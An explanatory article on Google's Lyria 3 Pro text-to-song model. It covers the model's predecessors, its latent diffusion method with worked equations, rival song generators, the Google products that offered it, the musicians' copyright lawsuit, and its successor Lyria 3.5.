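# Lyria 3 Pro: Google's March 2026 music generation model

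## What is Lyria 3 Pro and what came before it?

Lyria 3 Pro is an AI model that turns a written description into a song. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, developed the model, and Google released it on 25 March 2026. Its tracks last up to about three minutes and can include singing, with lyrics the model writes from the same description. Google has since released a successor, Lyria 3.5.

Google introduced Lyria 3, which made 30-second clips, five weeks before Lyria 3 Pro. In *Create longer musical tracks in the Gemini app with Lyria 3 Pro* (2026), a notice to customers of its office software, Google announced that tracks could now run to three minutes and that users could now ask for particular parts of a song (intros, verses, choruses and bridges). An intro sets the mood before the singing starts. Verses share a melody but have different words, the chorus repeats both its melody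 and its words, and the bridge is a contrasting passage that usually comes once, late in the song.

The two advances depend on each other. Thirty seconds has room for little more than a verse or a chorus, but a three-minute song needs a plan, because listeners expect to recognise the chorus when it returns after a different verse.

"Lyria 3" is the name of both the model family and the 30-second version from February. Google DeepMind published a single model card, a short public summary of how a model works and what its limits are, for "Lyria 3 and subsequent versions", so Lyria 3 Pro shares its card with the earlier release.

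### Models, prompts, APIs and the two copyrights in a song

A music generation model is a program that learns to make music by training on recordings, whereas older composing software followed rules written by programmers. According to Google DeepMind's model card, *Lyria 3* (2026), the developers trained the system on audio with text captions at different levels of detail. Training on these pairs links kinds of sound to kinds of description, so the model can produce new audio for a description that isn't in its training data.

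That description is the prompt. One of Google's own examples is "a comical R&B slow jam about a sock finding their match". It specifies the genre, the rough tempo and the subject, and leaves the melody, the instruments and nearly all the lyrics to the model. Researchers also study prompts as a record of what people want from these systems. *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (2025) examines prompts, tags and lyrics from two commercial services to find out who uses those services and how.

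Many people use Lyria 3 Pro inside one of Google's apps. Software developers reach it through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. A game studio's software, for example, can send a prompt and get an audio file back. The model runs on Google's servers, which lets the company filter requests, change the model or withdraw it. The alternative is to publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run a copy on their own computer. *Live Music Models* (2025) introduced Magenta RealTime, whose weights anyone can download, alongside a more powerful model that Google offers through an API.

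Copyright law treats a recorded song as two works. The musical composition is the music and any words, and its author is generally the composer and the lyricist. The sound recording is one fixed performance, and its author is the performer, the record producer or both. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration of Musical Compositions and Sound Recordings*, copyright in the recording does not substitute for copyright in the composition. A band that records a cover version, for example, makes a new recording of someone else's composition. Musicians who record their own songs may own both works, and the office lets them register both on one application if the ownership is exactly the same. A company that copies a song file to train a model therefore copies two works, perhaps with different owners. This bears on the lawsuit that independent musicians filed against Google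 on 6 March 2026 over the training of Lyria 3.

### Magenta and MusicLM, 2016 to 2023

Google's research on machine-made music goes back at least to June 2016, when its Google Brain team announced the Magenta project. Google's *Welcome to Magenta* (2016) set two goals: to advance machine learning for music and art, and to build a community of artists, coders and researchers around free, open tools. It described a lot of machine-generated music as good in small chunks but lacking a "long-term narrative arc". Some programs did produce pieces with a convincing overall shape, such as David Cope's Experiments in Musical Intelligence, which recombined patterns from human composers' works. But their structure came from outside and was not learned by the algorithm. In 2026, Lyria 3 Pro addressed the lack of long-term structure by letting users ask for a verse, a chorus and a bridge.

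The next landmark came in January 2023, when *MusicLM* (Agostinelli, Denk and colleagues, 2023) presented a text-to-music model trained on five million audio clips, or 280,000 hours of music. In a test, listeners heard pairs of ten-second clips and chose the one that better fitted a written caption. Each source of clips took part in 600 comparisons. MusicLM won 312, against 158 for Riffusion, another text-to-music model, and 97 for Mubert, a service that assembled tracks from sounds made by human musicians. Real recordings won 472. The listeners were told to ignore musical quality, so these figures measure only how well the clips matched the captions.

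MusicLM could already produce clips of up to five minutes, longer than anything Lyria 3 Pro makes, so length alone is a poor measure of what changed between 2023 and 2026. Agostinelli and colleagues trained the relevant part of the system on 30-second excerpts. To make longer clips, the model generated 15 seconds of music at a time, each based on the previous 15 seconds. The result stayed coherent in style, but the model couldn't bring back a chorus from a minute earlier because it used only the last 15 seconds. The researchers listed song structure ("introduction, verse, and chorus") as future work, together with lyrics and better vocals. They also found that the model misread negations and did not reliably follow prompts that put events in a precise order.

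Google did not release MusicLM at first. Agostinelli and colleagues worried about the misappropriation of creative work and wrote that they had "no plans to release models at this point". They had also tested how far the model memorised its training data. They gave it a coded version of up to ten seconds of a training recording, let it continue for five seconds, and compared the continuation with the original. Exact matches stayed below 0.2 per cent. A looser test, meant to catch passages that sound alike, found approximate matches for about 1 per cent, and the closest of these were passages with very little variety. These rates don't carry over directly to ordinary use, because the test started from the model's own training material, but even a low rate could produce many clips resembling existing recordings if the service were public.

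Fortune (2023) reported that copyright concerns were keeping MusicLM from the public, and that start-ups might be more willing to take the risk. Google changed course within four months. On 10 May 2023, Yim and Manickavasagam (2023), in *Turn ideas into music with MusicLM*, invited the public to sign up for a trial version, which made two tracks for each prompt and let the user award a trophy to the better one. Consistent with the earlier copyright concerns, the trial would not generate vocals or music by specific artists, according to Engadget's *Google opens up access to its text-to-music AI*.

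### The first Lyria models and the start-ups

Google DeepMind announced the first model named Lyria, which could generate vocals, on 16 November 2023. It powered Dream Track, an experiment for a limited group of people who make Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos. A user typed a topic and picked one of nine artists who had agreed to take part, including Charli XCX, John Legend and Sia. Dream Track then produced a 30-second soundtrack with lyrics, backing music and an AI-generated voice in that artist's style. Google DeepMind's *Transforming the future of music creation* (2023) still described continuity across phrases, verses and longer passages as hard for AI models because every second of music holds so much information.

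Meanwhile, start-ups made full-song generation popular. Suno, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened its song generator to the public in December 2023. Udio launched a rival service in April 2024. Its founding team included four former Google DeepMind researchers: David Ding, Charlie Nash, Conor Durkan and Yaroslav Ganin. All four appear in the credits of the first Lyria, published weeks before they founded the company.

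Systems could already generate audio from text before Suno and Udio combined the steps of making a song. According to The Conversation's *AI can now generate entire songs on demand*, their systems took one simple prompt and wrote lyrics, produced a voice to sing them and fitted the voice to generated music. Rolling Stone India's *AI-Music Arms Race* recalled that only a year earlier, many experts had thought complete, high-fidelity songs from text prompts were some way off. Lyria 3 Pro arrived about two years later, so it was much newer for Google than for the field.

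Google spent those two years mostly on other kinds of tools. In October 2024 it updated MusicFX DJ, an app that lets users blend several prompts with sliders while the music plays. It also changed Dream Track so that creators in the United States could make instrumental soundtracks in a range of genres, according to Google DeepMind's *New generative AI tools open the doors of music creation* (2024).

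Lyria 2 followed on 24 April 2025. Google DeepMind's *Music AI Sandbox, now with new features and broader access* (2025) presented it as part of a set of experimental tools for musicians, producers and songwriters, who could generate short parts, extend an uploaded clip, or change the style of a passage. Google aimed the tools at people who already made music and wanted help with parts of it, while Suno and Udio were selling something close to a finished song from a prompt. Adrie, one of the artists who tried Google's tools, told the company, "It's not as simple as typing a prompt and getting a perfect song."

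The same announcement introduced Lyria RealTime, which generates an endless stream of music that a player can steer. The model generates audio in short chunks, each shaped by the audio just before it and the current mix of prompts. Changes to the controls take effect within two seconds. Google DeepMind's *Lyria RealTime API* contrasts the model with text-to-song generators, explaining that its developers wanted to put the enjoyment of playing ahead of the finished product. Lyria RealTime was still available alongside Lyria 3 Pro in 2026.

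Lyria RealTime has the clearest technical link to MusicLM, because its developers adapted MusicLM's design. Lyria 3 instead uses latent diffusion, which starts from noise and removes it step by step. MusicLM and Lyria 3 Pro are therefore connected through Google's projects and people, not as smaller and larger versions of one program.

### Lyria 3 and the five weeks before Pro

Google released Lyria 3 on 18 February 2026 as a test feature of its AI assistant app, Gemini. Adults could use it in eight languages. They described an idea or uploaded a photo or video, and the app returned a 30-second track with matching cover art. Google's *A new way to express yourself* listed three improvements over earlier Lyria models: users no longer had to supply lyrics, they had more control over style, vocals and tempo, and the tracks were more realistic and musically complex.

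Google wrote in the post that "the goal of these tracks isn't to create a musical masterpiece" but to give people a fun way to express themselves. Music Business Worldwide's *Google just launched Lyria 3* identified the writers as Google product managers Joël Yawili and Myriam Hamed Torres, and took this to mean that Google was offering a tool for personal expression, not professional production. Google's *Create custom soundtracks with Lyria 3 in the Gemini app* (2026), published the same day for workplace customers, also suggested light uses, such as turning a "welcome to the team" email into a track or making an instrumental for a class presentation.

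By 25 March Google was also addressing people who make or buy music for a living. Its launch post, *Lyria 3 Pro*, offered the new model to businesses that need audio "at scale", for example for custom game soundtracks, and to music and video platforms that might build it into their own products, as well as to artists, producers and songwriters working on whole songs. Google's developer announcement, *Build with Lyria 3, our newest music generation model*, promised "Studio quality and speed". Music Business Worldwide's *Watch out Epidemic Sound* suggested in its headline that Epidemic Sound, which licenses ready-made soundtrack music to video makers, might lose business.

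The February and March statements don't strictly contradict each other. The remark about masterpieces concerned half-minute clips in a consumer app, and the March post still suggested vlogs and podcasts as uses for that app. A background track for a game can also be worth paying for without being a masterpiece. But the modest description fitted only the first five weeks of Lyria 3, and quoting it as Google's view of the whole family leaves out the part aimed at paying businesses.

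Google offered little evidence that professionals wanted the tool. Its launch post mentioned only two professionals. Yung Spielburg, a Grammy-winning producer, had used Lyria on the score of a Google DeepMind short film, and the DJ François K was using it on an unreleased song. Google wrote only that they had used "Lyria", without a version number, so neither example shows what Lyria 3 Pro could do in a studio.

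## How does the model turn a prompt into a song?

In its model card, Google DeepMind describes the design of Lyria 3 as "latent diffusion, applied to temporal audio latents". The model removes noise step by step from audio latents, a compressed sequence of numbers that represents a recording inside the model. "Temporal" presumably means the numbers follow the order of the music, so each group covers a short stretch of the track.

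Researchers outside Google have described the method in much more detail. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) sets out the mathematics in a common notation, and Stability AI, which makes the Stable Audio models, has published the workings of several systems. Their work explains how this kind of model operates, though Lyria's dimensions may be quite different.

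### Compressing sound into latents

Digital audio is a list of measurements of a sound wave. Stereo audio sampled at 44.1 kHz has 44,100 measurements per second for each of its two channels. Google's Japanese-language developer guide, *Lyria 3.5 で音楽を生成する*, gives this format for both the 30-second Lyria 3 Clip and the successor to Lyria 3 Pro. Three minutes of it contains about 15.9 million values (44,100 × 2 × 180). A model that worked on them directly would have to relate values millions of places apart to repeat a chorus.

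Developers therefore compress the audio with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns a recording into a much shorter sequence of latents, and the decoder turns the latents back into sound. During training, the developers compare the reconstruction with the original and adjust both networks to reduce the difference.

*Long-form music generation with latent diffusion* (Evans, Zukowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a Stability AI model whose autoencoder produces 21.5 frames a second. Each frame is a group of latent numbers covering about a twentieth of a second, so a three-minute song takes about 3,870 frames. *Stable Audio 3* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2026) halved the rate to about 10.76 frames a second, so the same song takes about 1,940. The model card gives no rate for Lyria, so these figures only illustrate the scale.

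Each frame in Stable Audio 3 replaces 4,096 samples from each of two channels, or 8,192 values, with 256 numbers. This makes the sequence 4,096 times shorter but reduces the amount of data by a factor of only 32, so three minutes of audio still takes about 496,000 numbers. The shorter length matters more because the generating network has to relate every frame to every other.

Compression also limits sound quality, because the generator can't restore anything the decoder can't reproduce. According to Modrzejewski and colleagues, decoders lose high frequencies, stereo image and phase coherence (the alignment of the waves that make up a sound) at high compression. Developers also want latents that are easy to generate. For Stable Audio 3, Evans and colleagues trained the autoencoder so that a simple calculation on the latents could recover which of the twelve notes of the scale were sounding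 and how much the left and right channels differed in level, which makes this information easily accessible to the generator.

### Learning to remove noise

With the autoencoder finished, the developers train a second network, which will generate new latents. They encode a real recording, mix its latents with random noise, and train the network to work out what the noise was. Modrzejewski and colleagues write the mixing step as:

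$$h_t = \alpha_t h_0 + \sigma_t \varepsilon$$

Here $h_0$ is the clean latents of the recording and $h_t$ is the noisy version. The noise $\varepsilon$ has the same size as the latents, and each of its numbers comes independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise level $t$ determines the weights $\alpha_t$ for the recording and $\sigma_t$ for the noise. As $t$ rises, the noise makes up more of the mixture. Although $t$ is usually called time, it is unrelated to the playing time of the music, and one value of $t$ applies to the whole excerpt.

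The training loss is the quantity that the developers try to make small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \hat{\varepsilon} - \varepsilon \rVert^2\right], \qquad \hat{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon_\theta(h_t, t, c)$$

The network $\varepsilon_\theta$ has adjustable weights $\theta$. It takes the noisy latents $h_t$, the noise level $t$ and a condition $c$, such as the recording's text caption, and returns $\hat{\varepsilon}$, its estimate of the noise. The double bars with their exponent mean the sum of the squared differences between the real noise and the estimate. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many recordings, noise levels and random draws of noise.

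Suppose one number in the clean latents is 1.5, its noise is −0.5, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.6. The noisy value is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.9. The network has to estimate the noise from that value, the other noisy values, the noise level and the caption. If its estimate is −0.4, the squared error is 0.01. Solving the first equation for the clean value, with −0.4 as the noise, gives 1.425, close to the true 1.5.

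Finding the noise is therefore equivalent to finding the music underneath it. The network trains at every noise level. When there is little noise, it learns to restore fine detail, such as the attack of a drum. When there is almost nothing but noise, the latents contain little information about the music, so it learns to rely on the caption and on what recordings with similar captions have in common.

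Google may have used a different loss from the one above, because the term "latent diffusion" covers several. Evans and colleagues call Stable Audio 3 a latent diffusion model, but they trained it with flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction from noise to clean latents ($h_0 - \varepsilon$) instead of the noise.

The model learns to follow prompts by training on music paired with captions. Another network, called a text encoder, turns each caption into numbers, and a mechanism called cross-attention lets every frame of the latents draw on every part of the text. For their 2024 model, Evans and colleagues built captions from random subsets of the information they had about each track, such as its instruments, moods and tempo, so that users could specify some properties and leave out others. Google DeepMind's captions for Lyria 3 also vary in detail, which probably has a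 similar benefit because the model learns from both short and long descriptions.

The model card lists text as the only input, although the Gemini app also accepts photos and videos. According to *Gemini's Music Generator*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the app converts these to text and passes the text to Lyria 3. If so, any detail of a photo that the text leaves out can't influence the song.

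### From noise to a finished track

To make a new song, the system starts with latents that are pure noise. Guided by the user's prompt, the network estimates the noise in them, and the software removes part of it. The network then makes a new estimate from the slightly cleaner latents, and the process repeats. The 2024 Stability AI model took 100 steps. At the end, the decoder turns the clean latents into a waveform. Different starting noise leads to a different song, so one prompt can produce many tracks.

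Many systems strengthen the influence of the prompt with classifier-free guidance. During training, the developers leave out the caption at random, so the network also learns to work without one. During generation, the software combines two estimates:

$$\hat{\varepsilon}_{\text{final}} = \hat{\varepsilon}_{\text{free}} + w\,(\hat{\varepsilon}_{\text{prompt}} - \hat{\varepsilon}_{\text{free}})$$

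The network makes the estimate $\hat{\varepsilon}_{\text{prompt}}$ with the user's prompt and $\hat{\varepsilon}_{\text{free}}$ without it, so the brackets contain the change the prompt makes. A weight $w$ above 1 exaggerates this change. Evans and colleagues set it to 7 in the 2024 model. A high weight improves prompt adherence (how closely the output follows the prompt) but makes the outputs less varied. The model card doesn't mention guidance, so it is unclear whether Lyria 3 uses it.

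Each step updates the whole track, so a longer song needs more computation per step but not more steps. Evans and colleagues generated 4 minutes 45 seconds of music in 13 seconds on one graphics processor. MusicGen, an open model from Meta that generates audio in sequence, took nearly 13 minutes for the same length. Further training can cut the number of steps, and the largest version of Stable Audio 3 produces up to 6 minutes 20 seconds in under two seconds on an H200, a data-centre chip.

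### Keeping a long song coherent

A model that can make a good 30-second clip may still be unable to make a good three-minute song. At 21.5 frames a second, the clip has 645 frames and the song has six times as many. The network has to relate the frames to one another, and the song has 36 times as many pairs of frames. Memory use and computation rise accordingly, and the music can go wrong in more ways.

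The training data pose another problem, because most earlier text-to-music models learned from clips of 10 to 30 seconds. Even a 30-second clip rarely contains both a first chorus and its return, so a model trained only on such clips has little chance to learn that choruses return. Developers could make longer pieces by continuing from what the model had already produced, but Evans and colleagues found that the results were coherent only from moment to moment. According to *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM*, a 2025 paper on generating written notes instead of sound, very long sequences also make it hard to learn how a melody should vary when a section repeats, especially from limited data.

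Evans and colleagues tried the most direct remedy, training on whole tracks. They trained the model for 70,000 processor hours on music of up to 3 minutes 10 seconds, then for another 15,000 on music of up to 4 minutes 45 seconds. In a listening test, 26 music producers and researchers rated the structure of its longest pieces as good, or about 4 out of 5, but the structure of its two-minute pieces as only fair, or about 3. The team suggested that many two-minute tracks in the training data were repetitive loops, which would have led the model to produce short pieces with little structure.

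The result shows that structure can emerge from training on long examples without a separate plan, but not how often, because the researchers chose outstanding outputs for the test. Listeners' ratings of structure also varied widely, and the music was instrumental.

Other developers split song generation into parts. DiffRhythm 2, a song generator from 2025, produces a song in blocks, each conditioned on the earlier ones. Planner-renderer systems use one model to plan the song and another to turn the plan into sound. The planner is usually a language model, which predicts one item at a time and works well for long sequences. The renderer is usually a diffusion or flow-matching model, which generates acoustic detail efficiently.

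The plan can take several forms. Qwen-Music, a 2026 system trained on more than five million hours of audio, first generates a vocal melody. YuE2, also from 2026, generates a score that users can edit. *SongBloom* (2025) sketches and renders each segment before sketching the next, and makes songs of up to 150 seconds. The *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026) also describes a model that supports explicit musical planning.

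Planning a song before rendering it has drawbacks. Modrzejewski and colleagues explain that the renderer learns from clean plans taken from real songs but later has to work from the planner's own plans, which contain mistakes. The sound gets worse if developers ignore this mismatch. *DiffRhythm+* (2025) adds that hybrid systems tend to be complex, and that their sequential part tends to make them slow. WanSong (2026) does without a planner and makes songs several minutes long with a single flow-matching model. The systems differ so much in training data and size that their results don't show which approach is best.

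### Fitting words to the music

Singing makes a long song even harder to generate. *Muse* (2026), which introduces an open song generator, lists matching the vocals to the lyrics as a separate problem from long-range coherence and consistency between sections. The model has to place the right words at the right moment, keep the same voice throughout, and produce an accompaniment that fits the words.

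A model that generates a song in sequence can keep the lyrics and audio in one sequence and work through them in order. Muse does this, with a separate style description for each section. YuE, an open model from 2025 that makes songs of up to five minutes, also predicts vocals and accompaniment as separate streams, so that loud instruments don't obscure the words.

A diffusion model works on the whole track at once, so it needs a way to determine when each word is sung. Jam, a small flow-matching model, accepts a time for each word. SegTune uses a language model to predict when each lyric line occurs, and applies separate descriptions to the verse and the chorus. DiffRhythm 2 generates the song block by block, which helps it learn the timing without labels.

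The available evidence about how Lyria 3 works comes from its outputs. The model card lists both lyrics and audio, and Google tells developers that Lyria 3 Clip always returns the song's lyrics and structure with the audio. Diffusion on audio latents produces sound, not text, so another component probably generates the words. If that component runs first, its lyrics and list of sections could act as a plan for the audio, as in the planner-renderer systems. The model card doesn't describe such an arrangement, though, and the system could instead add the description of the structure afterwards.

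### Models that generate music token by token

MusicLM and Magenta RealTime use a different method. Their encoders turn sound into tokens, which are entries from a fixed list, like words in a vocabulary. A language model then predicts the tokens in order, and a decoder turns them into audio.

One token can't capture a moment of music accurately, so these encoders use several. The first token represents the closest available match to the sound, the second represents the closest match to the remaining error, and so on. The early tokens give a rough version that the later ones correct.

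MusicLM works in three stages. It first predicts "semantic" tokens, which carry the long-range structure of the music, then coarse tokens for the sound itself, and finally fine ones. Magenta RealTime has a single language model. According to *Live Music Models*, it produces 25 frames a second with 16 tokens each, or 400 tokens a second, each with 1,024 possible values. It generates two seconds at a time, using the previous ten seconds as context. To save time, it keeps only the four coarsest tokens in each frame of that context.

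| Representation | One second | Three minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 44.1 kHz stereo audio | 88,200 sample values | 15.9 million values |
| Stable Audio 3 | about 10.8 frames | about 1,940 frames |
| Stability AI's 2024 model | 21.5 frames | about 3,870 frames |
| MusicGen (32 kHz, mono) | 200 tokens | 36,000 tokens |
| Magenta RealTime | 400 tokens | 72,000 tokens |

The lengths in the table show how long a sequence each model has to handle. They don't measure how much information the sequence holds, because a token is a single choice from a list and a latent frame can hold hundreds of numbers. Magenta RealTime would need 90 chunks for a three-minute song, and with ten seconds of context it would have the same trouble as MusicLM in repeating an earlier chorus.

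That limit is acceptable in a live instrument, where the player provides the direction and the music has no fixed end. Generating in order also lets playback start straight away, and on an H100 chip Magenta RealTime generates music 1.8 times faster than it plays. Lyria RealTime shares the token-based design. Diffusion over a whole track suits a song with a beginning and an end. Modrzejewski and colleagues cite one comparison that used the same data and network design for both methods and found trade-offs in quality, speed and control, so neither is better in general.

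### The token pipeline in the musicians' complaint

In *Kogon v. Google*, a proposed class action over the training of Lyria 3, musicians describe a token-based process. According to Google's summary of their complaint in its 8 June motion to dismiss (Google, 2026), they allege that Google converts recordings into tokens, trains a model to predict sequences of tokens as a language model predicts text, and teaches the model to associate combinations of tokens with written descriptions.

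This closely matches MusicLM and Magenta RealTime, but not the model card for Lyria 3. Google's motion doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because it describes the process as the plaintiffs' allegation without confirming or correcting it. Google didn't need to do either, since it argued that the claims fail even if the alleged facts are true.

Both descriptions could be partly right, since a planner-renderer system can use tokens for the plan and diffusion for the sound. The card's one line is compatible with this, but it implies that diffusion is central to generating the audio, so the MusicLM paper is a poor guide to how Lyria 3 works internally.

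The difference between the two kinds of model may matter little for the main copyright question, because both learn from encoded copies of recordings. It matters more for a side argument about voiceprints, measurements of a voice that can identify the singer. Google pointed out that anyone can inspect Magenta RealTime, which it described as "sharing Lyria's architecture", and that the musicians had found no voiceprints in it. But Magenta RealTime shares the architecture of Lyria RealTime, so if Lyria 3 is a latent diffusion model, the absence of voiceprints in Magenta RealTime is weak evidence about Lyria 3.

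### What Google disclosed about training

The model card says more about the model's training than its design. Google DeepMind added text captions to audio whose origin the card doesn't specify. It removed duplicates, which makes a model less likely to memorise repeated recordings, and filtered the data for safety and quality. It trained the model on Tensor Processing Units, Google's own AI chips.

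The model card also lists conditional pre-training and supervised fine-tuning among its measures against risks. It doesn't define "conditional pre-training", but the term usually means labelling the training examples, for instance for quality or unwanted content, so that developers can later steer the model towards one kind of output. In supervised fine-tuning, a model trains further on a smaller set of selected examples.

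The last training step on the list is reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback. People rate the outputs, or a "critic", presumably another model, scores them, and the developers adjust the generator to earn higher scores. Modrzejewski and colleagues give the general goal as maximising:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\left[r(x,c)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid c)\right)\right]$$

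The score for a track $x$ made from a prompt $c$ is $r(x,c)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ again means an average, here over prompts and the tracks the model makes from them. The model being trained is $p_\theta$, and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same model before this stage. KL measures how much $p_\theta$ differs from $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for that difference. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange outputs that happen to score well.

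Feedback of this kind is common in song generation. The tutorial's comparison lists such a stage for 11 of 25 song systems from 2025 and 2026. Listeners can easily hear a wrong word or an unstable voice, but developers find it hard to express such faults in a training loss. The drawback is that feedback may make the outputs more alike. Google DeepMind listed the step as a safety measure, so it is unclear how much the company also used feedback to improve the music.

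The card doesn't give the parameter count (the number of adjustable weights in the network), dataset size or latent rate. Other developers have published all three. The generating network in Stability AI's 2024 model has 1.1 billion parameters, and the model was trained on 19,500 hours of audio. Google itself disclosed that Magenta RealTime was trained on about 190,000 hours of mostly instrumental stock music. But developers of commercial song generators usually keep such details secret, and Suno and Udio haven't even disclosed what type of model they use.

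The card also leaves out how Lyria 3 Pro differs from the 30-second version. Google DeepMind might have trained the same network further on longer recordings, as Stability AI did to extend its model's output from 3 minutes 10 seconds to 4 minutes 45 seconds. It might instead have built a larger network or added a planning stage. The five-week gap between the releases doesn't show which it did, because Google could have been developing both models well before February.

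## Which Google products offered it, and what has replaced it?

On 25 March 2026, Google added Lyria 3 Pro to the Gemini app, the video editor Google Vids, the cloud platform Vertex AI, its tools for software developers, and the music-making service ProducerAI. The Gemini app offered it only to paying customers at first, but ProducerAI offered it to free users from the start. Google has since brought Lyria 3.5 to most of these products. In late November, its cloud platform still listed Lyria 3 Pro, with no retirement date.

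### The Gemini app

People with personal accounts initially needed Google AI Pro or Google AI Ultra, the two higher tiers of Google's consumer subscription. Workplace users needed one of several editions of Google Workspace, the company's office software, or an AI add-on. The rollout took one to three days from 25 March, according to a copy of Google's notice on Devicebase. Two weeks later, Google announced in *Expanding access to longer musical tracks in the Gemini app* (2026) that more customers could use the model.

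| Type of account | From 25 March 2026 | Added on 9 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Standard, Plus | Starter |
| Enterprise | Standard, Plus | Starter |
| Education | Google AI Pro for Education add-on | Fundamentals, Standard, Plus |
| Other Workspace | AI Expanded Access and AI Ultra Access add-ons | Frontline Starter, Standard and Plus; Nonprofits |
| Personal | Google AI Pro, Google AI Ultra | Google AI Plus |

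Users had to be adults, so the Education editions gave access to teachers and university students but not to most school pupils. Employers could also block music generation through the settings that Workspace administrators use to turn the Gemini app on or off. The model worked in English, Japanese, Korean, Hindi, Spanish, Portuguese, German and French.

Neither notice mentioned people without a subscription, but by May they could make up to five full-length tracks a day, each up to three minutes long, as well as ten 30-second tracks. Subscribers could make up to 10 full-length tracks a day with AI Plus, 20 with AI Pro and 100 with AI Ultra. Google's table of limits doesn't name the model, but Lyria 3 Pro was the one it had introduced for three-minute tracks. Free access probably began after 9 April, since AI Plus was the lowest consumer tier in that day's notice.

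The Gemini app limited Lyria 3 Pro to paying users for the first few weeks, but free users had access a month or two later. ProducerAI never limited it to paying users. Summaries often describe the model as being for paying users only, which is therefore a mistake.

Google later stopped counting tracks separately in the Gemini app and gave each user a general allowance. Music, images and video use it up faster than ordinary chat, so making a lot of videos leaves less for songs. People without a plan get the standard allowance, AI Plus subscribers get twice that, and AI Pro subscribers get four times the standard. AI Ultra subscribers get 5 or 20 times as much as AI Pro subscribers, depending on their plan.

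### Google Vids and the tools for businesses and developers

Google began offering Lyria 3 and Lyria 3 Pro in Google Vids, its AI-assisted video-making app, in the week of the launch. Workspace customers and AI Pro and Ultra subscribers could use the models to add custom music to videos, such as marketing clips, without leaving the app.

The limits in Vids are tighter than those the Gemini app had in May. In early December, Google's *About AI usage limits* listed a monthly limit of 10 full tracks for each Business Starter user, 20 for each user of the Standard and Plus editions for businesses and enterprises, and 100 for each user with the AI Expanded Access add-on. A request to "try again" counts as another track. Schools with the Education Fundamentals or Standard edition get no music generation in Vids, although Google had given both editions Lyria 3 Pro in the Gemini app.

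Businesses that needed music in large quantities got the model through Vertex AI, which Google has since renamed Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google released it there as a public preview, so any customer could use it before Google declared it finished, but with fewer guarantees. According to Google's cloud documentation, customers could use the preview commercially and share its output with other people, so a studio could sell a game containing the music without waiting for the final version.

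Developers building music tools could use Lyria 3 Pro through the Gemini API and Google AI Studio, a website for trying out Google's models. According to the API's changelog, Google released Lyria 3 Pro for full songs and Lyria 3 Clip for 30-second clips on 25 March.

In February, Google added the original Lyria 3 to Dream Track, YouTube's soundtrack generator for Shorts, and began extending the tool to creators outside the United States. Dream Track was not among the launch products for Lyria 3 Pro.

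### ProducerAI, now Google Flow Music

ProducerAI began outside Google. Its founders had made Riffusion, one of the first text-to-music apps, according to MusicRadar's *Google's ProducerAI can create customized instruments and effects in your browser*. Co-founder Seth Forsgren (2026) recalled in *Google Flow Music and Believe bring next-gen tools to artists* that he and his bandmates started ProducerAI because they wanted a tool for exploring and sharing their own musical ideas.

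Google bought ProducerAI in February 2026, days after releasing Lyria 3, and made it part of Google Labs, its division for experimental products. The rapper Lecrae and the duo The Chainsmokers were already using the service. Elias Roman (2026), a senior director at Google Labs, announced the move in *ProducerAI* on 24 February. He had sold Google an earlier music start-up, Songza, in 2014.

In ProducerAI, a user makes a song by chatting with an AI agent, a program that works out what steps a request needs and carries them out with other tools. Roman's example starts with "make a lofi beat", meaning a relaxed, slightly rough-sounding rhythm track. After hearing the result, the user might ask for a stronger bass or an echo on particular sounds. Each request changes the existing song, so the user doesn't have to put everything into the first prompt.

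The service combined Lyria 3 with Google's language model Gemini, image generator Nano Banana and video generator Veo. Google hasn't explained exactly how the models work together. Gemini presumably interprets the conversation and sends instructions to Lyria, which makes the audio, while Nano Banana and Veo make cover art and music videos.

Google renamed the service Google Flow Music around 20 April, the date of King of Computer Media's *Google Names Its Music Expansion ‘Google Flow Music’* (2026). The new name matched Flow, Google's AI video tool. According to 9to5Google's *Google renames brand-new ProducerAI music editor to ‘Google Flow Music’*, users could now replace or extend chosen parts of a track. For example, they could ask for five versions of a guitar solo and keep the best, turn a quiet piano introduction into a loud dubstep passage, or replace several choruses at once.

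Flow Music provides this kind of revision, but the model itself does not. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google brings its Lyria 3.5 music model to every Gemini user* that when Lyria 3.5 reached the Gemini API, the API handled each request independently, so a follow-up prompt couldn't edit an earlier clip. Developers who want an editor like Flow Music have to build the editing features separately.

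Flow Music also includes Spaces, where users describe an instrument or effect in plain language and the software builds it as a small app. These range from a simple keyboard to a modular system, in which users connect sound-processing units with virtual cables. Other users can adapt the apps and share their versions. Spaces was at first separate from song generation, but on 24 July Google added song generation and editing to it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Google’s Flow Music adds song generation, editing and stem splitting to Spaces*. The update also let users split a recording into stems, which are separate tracks for parts such as the vocals and drums.

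ProducerAI had free and paid plans worldwide when it joined Google, and users on both got Lyria 3 Pro in March. Google later listed Flow Music among the benefits of Google AI Ultra. On 6 May, Google announced a partnership with Believe, a company that develops artists' careers, to offer Flow Music and Lyria 3 Pro to musicians at Believe and its distribution service, TuneCore.

### Lyria 3.5

Google released Lyria 3.5 in Flow Music on 29 July 2026, four months after Lyria 3 Pro. Google (2026) said the new model produces more complex and natural-sounding melodies, and better lyrics that follow the prompt and song structure more closely. It also said the singing is more realistic and expressive, with clearer pronunciation, and that users can control a track's tempo and duration more easily.

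These are Google's own descriptions. Google published no new benchmark results with the model, as 李 noted in *谷歌AI音乐再升级* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Music Business Worldwide's *Watch out, Suno* presented the release as a challenge to the song generator Suno.

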